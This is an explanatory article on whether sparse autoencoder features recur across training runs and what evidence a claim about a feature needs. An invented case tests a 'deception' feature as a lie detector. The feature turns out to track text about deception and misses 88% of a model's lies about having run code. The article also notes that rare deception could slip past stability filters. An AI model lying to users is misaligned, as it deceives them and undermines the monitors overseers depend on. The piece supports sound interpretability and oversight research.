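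Researchers can also combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues describe ensembling as a method that can put the features from all the runs into one large dictionary, whereas their own method keeps only the features that recur most often. The resulting SAE had slightly better explanation scores than a standard SAE and a probing accuracy of 0.673, compared with 0.656. It did slightly worse on two tests that remove selected features to change what a classifier can detect, scoring 0.258 against the standard SAE's 0.269 on one and 0.090 against 0.107 on the other. Selecting stable features therefore made the dictionary more reproducible but not clearly better for other purposes.

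### Why might a true feature fail to return?

SAEs often miss rare features because learning them barely reduces the training loss. For example, if a feature were active on one token in ten million, a training set of 500 million tokens would contain about 50 examples of it.

Suppose also that each run has a 10% chance of learning this feature. If one run finds it, a second run will miss it nine times out of ten, and a researcher who keeps only features that return will usually throw it away. But across 20 runs, the chance that at least one finds it is

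$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

Researchers can therefore train more SAEs either to collect rare features, by combining all the features into one dictionary, or to filter them out, by keeping only the most stable features.

This matters for safety if the behaviour of concern is rare, such as deception that occurs only in unusual circumstances. Song and colleagues raise a related concern about fairness. Features for minority groups or languages with little training text may be less consistent, so researchers who rely on consistency may overlook them.

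Failure to reappear in another training run is weaker evidence against a rare feature than against a common one, because every run has plenty of examples from which to learn a common feature. A rare, unstable feature may still not be real. Many unstable features in GPT-2 respond to word fragments such as "Tor", and some of them may be arbitrary products of one run. But failure to reappear is never conclusive, because even a common feature can fail to reappear if there are several equally good ways to divide a concept.

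### How much is lost when unstable features are removed?

Discarding unstable features would be less risky if they contributed almost nothing to a model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by randomly choosing some stable features and four times as many unstable ones, then removing each group from the SAE's reconstruction. Choosing more unstable features made the two groups' total activity roughly equal, because unstable features are active less often and less likely to reach very high values. The researchers repeated the selection ten times for each group size.

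They measured the damage to reconstruction by

$$\text{EV}(M)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(-M)}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(-M)}$ is the reconstruction without the features in group $M$, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation vector and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

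Removing the unstable features did much less damage on both measures, even though there were four times as many of them. This is good evidence that stable features carry more of the information GPT-2 uses on ordinary text. The reconstruction result may exaggerate the difference, because squared error gives more weight to the loss of large activations. Removing one activation of strength 4 from an accurate reconstruction adds 16 to the squared error, while removing activations of strength 1 from four different tokens adds 4 in total. The prediction test doesn't have this bias built in, and it gave the same ranking.

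Another experiment in the same study supports the same conclusion. After brief training, an SAE built from the features that returned least often still reconstructed activations poorly, and worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same time. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the SAE built from the most stable features, some of those features changed into ones that return less often. They conclude that less stable directions can help reconstruction and are not just random artifacts.

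Neither experiment can rule out an important rare feature, because both measure averages. Suppose removing a feature makes the correct next token about 150 times less likely, but only on one token in a million. The loss on that token rises by about 5, while the average loss rises by only 0.000005. The unstable features in GPT-2 were active on about 1,800 tokens per million on average, so the experiment mainly tested features far more common than the one in this example. It also removed features in random groups, so a few unstable features could be essential on the passages where they are active without noticeably changing their group's result.

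## What evidence should support a claim that a unit is real?

A researcher who calls a unit real may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own test. Suppose someone trains a single SAE on a chat model and finds a feature that a language model describes as "the model is deceiving the user", and that description gets a detection score of 0.90. If the description were right, the feature could serve as a lie detector. But the score is evidence for only one of the claims in this table.

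| Claim | Test | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits | Score it on held-out passages, over several draws and with near misses | Whether another run would contain the feature |
| The feature returns | Train SAEs with several other seeds, state the matching rule and compare with chance | Whether the description is accurate, or whether all the runs share an error |
| Training the language model produced it | Repeat the work on a copy with random weights | Whether the trained model uses the feature |
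| The model uses it | Remove or amplify the feature, and do the same with frozen or random dictionaries | Whether other features would have the same effect |
| It is the right unit, not one of several | Try other widths and compare subspaces | Whether a dictionary nobody has tried would divide things better |

Few papers need all five tests. A claim that one feature in one SAE is active on legal citations needs only an explanation score. A proposal to use a feature to monitor a model for deception needs much more evidence, because people may rely on the feature in situations nobody has tested.

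### Does the description fit?

The score of 0.90 comes from one draw of passages, so the researcher repeats the test on five new draws of 200 passages that were not shown to the explainer. The scores range from 0.86 to 0.91. The high score wasn't due to a lucky draw, but the description could still be wrong.

A feature for deception by the model may be hard to distinguish from one for text about deception. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a similar ambiguity in a translation model. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active on male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. To find out which, researchers need to test the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors.

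The researcher therefore collects conversations that separate the topic from the model's honesty, with these invented results:

| Conversations | Feature active |
|---|---|
| Honest answers about fraud | 85 of 100 |
| Lies about whether the model has run some code | 12 of 100 |
| Honest answers about whether it has run some code | 5 of 100 |

The feature responds to the topic, and as a lie detector it would miss 88% of these lies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a feature's *recall*, the share of a concept's occurrences that activate it, because absorption can leave gaps that the feature's description omits.

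The researcher changes the description to "text about deception". The new description scores 0.84 on average over five draws, even when the passages where the feature is inactive include near misses such as honest mistakes. Training more SAEs would not have exposed the original error, because each might have contained the same feature and been given the same wrong description for it.

### How many seeds does a claim need?

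Suppose a feature has a match in all $N$ other runs. If its reappearance probability is $p$ and the seeds are independent, the chance of this result is $p^N$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/N}.$$

| Other runs, all with a match | 95% lower bound on reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
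| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

If a feature matches in both of two other runs, its true probability of reappearing could still be as low as 0.22, at 95% confidence. A researcher needs 59 other runs without a miss, or 93 with one miss, to show with the same confidence that the probability is at least 0.95, the cut-off that Gerasimov and colleagues use for stable features. Even with their 95 other runs, a feature that barely counts as stable, with 91 matches, has a lower confidence bound of about 0.91.

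Absence is equally hard to establish. By the same calculation, a feature missing from two other runs could still have a probability of up to 0.78 of reappearing in a given run.

Song and colleagues write that, in their experience, two or three runs are enough to estimate a dictionary's average PW-MCC. An average over 16,384 pairs of features is steady because much of the variation between pairs cancels out. If the similarities had a standard deviation of 0.2 and varied independently, the standard error from a single pair of runs would be under 0.002. Three runs can therefore measure how similar two dictionaries are overall, but they provide almost no information about whether any one feature will recur.

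The lower bound is also valid only if the researcher chose the feature before looking at the other runs. If 1,000 features each have a 70% chance of returning in any given run, about 28 will match in all ten other runs by luck. A researcher who reported only those 28 would give each a lower bound of 74%, which is higher than its true chance of returning.

A count of matches means little without the matching rule. Researchers should state the similarity threshold, whether encoder weights must also match, whether opposite directions count as similar, and which features they excluded. Jedryszek and Crook, for example, count a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

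To test whether the deception feature reappears, the researcher trains ten more SAEs with new seeds and data orders. Eight contain a feature whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7, and no randomly rotated dictionary does. The estimated probability that the feature reappears is 0.8, with a 95% lower bound of 0.49.

### Did training the language model produce it?

SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also have features with high explanation scores, so the researcher trains one on a copy of the chat model with random weights for comparison. The deception feature has no counterpart in this second SAE, so the researcher looks for the feature that best fits "text about deception", using one set of passages to choose it and another to score it.

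The best candidate responds to the word "lie" and scores 0.61, while the trained model's feature scores 0.84. This difference is good evidence that training produced more than a detector for a single word.

### Does the model use it?

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activity and measure the effect on the output. A close match between directions can't replace this test. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to compress 32 ground-truth features into eight dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. The network represented 22 of the features well, and Bal looked for SAE features whose directions matched them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matches were never active when the corresponding ground-truth feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in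 a poorly trained one.

One cause is that the network stored some pairs of ground-truth features in opposite directions. If researchers ignore the sign of the cosine, a single SAE feature matches both features in such a pair, but it can be active for only one. Adding or subtracting its direction can still steer the network towards either. The same SAE feature may therefore be useless for monitoring a concept but effective for steering towards it. Bal also tested a published GPT-2 SAE, but only seven of 83 concepts had a match. One of the seven matches was inactive in this way, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

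Interventions need controls, because many changes to a model's activations will affect its output. Lee and colleagues warn that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that every test used to argue for a new SAE design also be run on SAEs with frozen parts. Their reason is that an SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values did as well as a fully trained one on causal editing.

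Suppose the researcher removes the deception feature while the chat model answers 1,000 questions on which it often lies, and false answers fall from 40% to 34%. Random variation in the answers would rarely produce a drop this large. But removing equally active features from an SAE with a frozen decoder lowers the rate by as much as seven percentage points. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the model uses this particular feature to deceive.

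### Do better descriptions make features more useful?

An accurately described feature may still be a poor tool for changing a model's behaviour. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each an average explanation score and a steering score. To steer, they added a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model wrote. A judge then rated whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

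The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among those with about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

In one study, researchers selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by 53% on average over an earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering performance and explanation scores fell to about zero. Because the study compares whole SAEs, it can't show how closely the two are linked among individual features. The result is still a good reason not to choose an SAE for steering by its average explanation score.

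### Is it the right unit?

The researcher next trains an SAE four times as wide. It replaces the deception feature with separate features for financial fraud, lies in fiction and political propaganda, and all three have accurate descriptions. This result counts against calling the original feature a basic unit of the model, although neither dictionary is wrong.

A subspace comparison can help explain the two runs without a match. In each run, the researcher takes the five features most active on the same passages and measures how much of the original direction lies in the subspace they span. That subspace captures 80% of the direction's squared length, whereas five random directions would capture only about 0.1% if the activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. These runs therefore contain most of the same information but divide it differently among their features.

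### What if a claim combines several units?

Many interpretability claims concern circuits, and each additional unit in a circuit makes the result more likely to change between runs. If a circuit uses five SAE features that each have an independent 75% chance of reappearing in a second run, that run has only a 24% chance of containing all five.

Conclusions can change even when the units stay the same. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The units were attention heads and feedforward layers, which are parts of the model and can be identified without an SAE. A circuit was a subset of the 32,491 connections between components.

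Mahale searched for circuits using different combinations of seven analysis choices, including the search method, the method of disabling components, the success metric and the prompt wording. Every option came from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the model responsible and the circuit's size. Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main experiment.

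Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these circuits, chosen at random, led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers.

Part of this disagreement comes from size, because the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. That average includes more than 2,600 very large circuits that all had the same statement. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, the original statements differed in 34% to 58% of same-size pairs.

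The circuits were not arbitrary, since random circuits of the same size disagreed more often (38% against 27%). The study covers one model and one task, and it weights every combination equally, although competent analysts might agree to avoid some. But standardizing a single choice would not solve the problem, because even fixing the measure of success, which had the largest effect, still left a rate of 59.4%.

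Mahale's study suggests that varying only the seed is a weak test of a claim about an SAE feature. In that study, the seed determined which prompts the analysis used, and fixing it lowered the disagreement by only 0.1 percentage points. A claim about a feature also depends on the SAE's design, width and sparsity, and on the matching threshold. Researchers could report the share of reasonable settings under which their claim holds. Mahale proposes a similar rule for regulatory filings, under which the most common statement must account for at least 80% of the combinations even at the loosest tolerance.

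### How much does this evidence cost?

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, training ten more SAEs on the same GPU would take five days, and training 59 would take about a month. Searching the new SAEs for one feature would add almost no time.

Researchers can save effort by running the easiest tests first. In the invented case, a test on 300 conversations ruled out the lie detector before anyone needed to train a second SAE. Statistics from a single run, such as how close a feature's neighbours are, can also help researchers decide which features justify retraining.

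Another compute-intensive test checks whether removing a feature's match has the same effect as removing the feature itself, which means running the rest of the model for every feature. When Li required the same effect from the matches in all four other runs, only 8%, 33% and 58% of features passed in the three settings tested on image encoders. Li's comparison at the SAE's own layer takes less compute and was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on encoder and decoder similarities.

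These shortcuts work well for screening many features but are risky for a single important one. One of Li's pairs differed by well under the limit of 0.25 at the layer but by 0.451 at the output. This discrepancy persisted on a new set of images.

### What should a paper report?

Existing checklists each cover part of the evidence. The checklist from van der Ben and colleagues covers how researchers obtained an explanation score and how stable the score is, but not retraining the SAE. Reporting PW-MCC, as Song and colleagues propose, would cover retraining but not the accuracy of descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues propose a protocol that includes three baselines with frozen parts, the same tests for all of them, and several seeds where feasible. They advise reading the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

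Lan and colleagues propose broader guidelines, including random controls, interventions and reports of negative cases. They also want a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications and criticisms after publication. They warn that a completed checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The researcher in the invented case could tick every box, even though several of the results went against the original claim. The wording of the claim has to reflect those results, and for this feature a careful author could publish the following sentence:

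> One SAE trained on this model has a feature that is active on text about deception (average detection score 0.84, including near misses), and 8 of 10 SAEs trained with other seeds contain a match (95% lower bound 0.49). However, the feature does not activate on most of the model's own lies, and we found no good evidence that the model uses it to deceive. A wider SAE also splits it into narrower features.
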